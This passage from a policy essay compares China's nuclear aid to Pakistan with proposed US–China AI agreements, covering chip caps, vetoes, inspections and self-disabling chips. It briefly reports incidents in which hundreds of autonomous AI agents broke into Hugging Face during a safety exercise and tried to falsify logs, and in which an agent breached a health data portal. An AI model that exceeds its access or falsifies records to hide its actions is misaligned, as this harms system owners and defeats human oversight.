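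The argument from fear also depends on what leaders believe when the sale is made. Chinese leaders do not seem to have feared a Pakistani bomb, and Deng Xiaoping's stated objection was to its cost. Scher and colleagues themselves wrote in 2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to stop AI development. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials in a race may accept a large risk of losing control of AI if they think they would otherwise fall behind.

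The cap makes this harder. It is set well below the level expected to be dangerous, because nobody can say in advance how much training is too much. That is sensible, but it means that almost any single breach would probably be harmless. A warhead design had an obvious purpose, but a patron could tell itself, perhaps correctly, that a client's model of GPT-4's size threatened nobody, and the next sale would be only slightly larger.

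Recent incidents have made the fear more concrete. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that during a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and tried to falsify the logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. In late September 2026, after such incidents, the US and Chinese governments agreed to talk. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping had adopted the term "super intelligence" for the technology and that the next exchange was due by November.

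According to InfoCom's Greek-language report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House gave no starting date for the US-China AI incident channel and did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would have to share. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents.

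The talks have since begun. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the two countries were setting up a direct channel for warnings. He also expected them to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. His reported remarks did not mention supplies to other countries. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

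The United States and China both fear accidents, and a warning channel addresses that fear. Restraining their clients requires more, because each government would have to refuse business and favours to its friends and trust the other to do the same. In Coe and Vaynman's account, great-power collusion over nuclear weapons also requires this restraint and trust. The US exemption for India in 2008 weakened that trust in South Asia, and American chip sales in the Gulf could similarly weaken Beijing's trust if Washington asked China to hold back in Pakistan. Scher and colleagues put hotlines and information sharing in the early stages of a six-stage plan and binding limits in the later ones, so by their scheme the two countries have barely started.

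### Remedies for the nuclear failures

Each main failure in the Chinese–Pakistani case suggests a rule for AI. The two proposals include only some of these rules.

| Failure in the nuclear case | Rule it suggests | Scher and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague exemption for old contracts | Closed, published list of them | No exemption for sales; past exports to outsiders not covered | Not addressed |
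| Beijing disowned a state company | Governments answer for their firms | Clear for training and research, less so for sales | Licences for each sale |
| Washington dropped its sanctions | Penalties that take effect automatically | Left to the Council | Fines, prosecution and supply bans, imposed by national authorities |
| The warhead design went on to Libya | No transfer to third parties | Approval for each movement of chips | Notice of every resale; chips that disable themselves |
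| China could block any finding | No veto for the accused | Both founding members hold a veto | No common body; states act alone |

The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues has no grandfather clause. From the start, members could not sell chips to outsiders without authorisation, which the technical body would refuse by default. Members would also have to register their own large clusters within 120 days and update the register every 90 days. But each member registers only clusters in its own jurisdiction, so no list would include chips that it had already sold to a non-member. A fairly simple remedy would be for exporters to publish every past delivery to a non-member, with serial numbers and any promise to repair or replace the chips. Others could check this list against manufacturers' sales records, which Scher and colleagues already want inspectors to use. When the Nuclear Suppliers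 Group admitted China in 2004, it relied on an unpublished list.

The draft covers companies unevenly. Article IV forbids members to "permit any entity" in their jurisdiction to break the training cap, and the research ban also covers companies explicitly. But the export rule provides only that "no Party sells or transfers" chips without authorisation. A government could read that as covering only its own sales, and a supplier might then repeat China's excuse for the ring magnets. The draft would be safer if it made members responsible for any sale from their territory, whether or not they knew of it. A government would also find it harder to claim ignorance because inspectors would follow each chip from the factory.

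The draft also protects whistleblowers, and members would offer asylum to people who reported violations and to their families. Khan wrote down what he knew about the uranium only two decades later, and these protections would give an engineer at a secret data centre a safer way to speak much earlier.

Penalties are harder to fix. In 1996 the Clinton administration gave up sanctions over the magnets in return for a Chinese promise. Under the draft, the Executive Council "can" call for sanctions or demand that a member give up hardware, which leaves just as much room to bargain. A penalty is more likely to be applied if it takes effect automatically. Hendrycks and colleagues propose chips that stop working unless their digital authorisation is regularly renewed, and Scher and colleagues mention a version in which several countries must approve each renewal. A client's cluster would then shut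 down by default, and its patron would have to persuade the other countries to keep it running.

No one could have put such a lock on uranium. But the locks have to be built into the chips at the factory, and the estimate Scher and colleagues consider most relevant is that secure ones would take two to five years to develop. They had seen no significant progress by late 2025. Even secure locks would not stop a client from running stolen or donated model weights on older chips.

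A ban on passing chips to third parties would work if officials could check where the chips were. Hendrycks and colleagues want sellers to report every resale, and chips that can estimate their own location from signal delays. No one has a comparable method for tracking model weights, so the only reliable rule is not to hand them over. A patron can let a client use a model over the internet without giving it the weights, much as a country might sell electricity from a reactor it keeps. The draft agreement allows this, since non-members could still rent monitored chips in member states, although according to the draft, members could ban that too.

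The veto is the agreement's most serious flaw. Under Article X, the Council must agree unanimously before a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Since China and the United States would be its only initial members, either could block an inspection of its own factories or of a client that had joined. China's ability to block decisions is also why the Nuclear Suppliers Group never ruled on the Chashma reactors. The stated model for these inspections is the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. No member requested one in the convention's first quarter-century, so a better voting rule does not guarantee that governments will request inspections.

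Some of the draft's other vetoes do no harm, because they block risky activity and leave enforcement alone. Either country's inspectors can refuse a large training run, and either country can stop the sale of chipmaking machines to another member. If China had needed the consent of all the other suppliers for each reactor it sold to Pakistan, one objection would have been enough to stop the sale. An AI agreement could require every member's consent for supplies, and let inspections and penalties go ahead unless every member agreed to cancel them. The two great powers might refuse to join on those terms, and the draft gives them vetoes on the view that no agreement is viable without both.

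Under the draft, only members could buy AI chips freely or run large clusters. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly every other country, and they propose economic sanctions where persuasion fails. Members would agree not to impede reasonable measures against an outsider's AI project. But they are only "encouraged, but not obligated" to help detect one, so a patron could withhold what it knew.

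As a last resort, Article XII allows any member with credible evidence to sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment without a vote beforehand. The other members promise not to treat such an attack as a provocation, so a patron that signed would have given up the right to retaliate on its client's behalf, but the client would have made no such promise. Pakistan has nuclear weapons, partly because of earlier Chinese help, so any government would hesitate to bomb a data centre there. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer cyberattacks that spoil training without an obvious cause, which would be less dangerous but would not help against a model the client already had.

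The threat of attack could also lead a client to ask its patron for help. Fear of an air raid on Kahuta was one of General Zia's reasons for asking China for uranium. A government that expected a strike on its data centre would have a similar reason to ask for finished weights, because it could store copies in many places and an air raid could not destroy them all.
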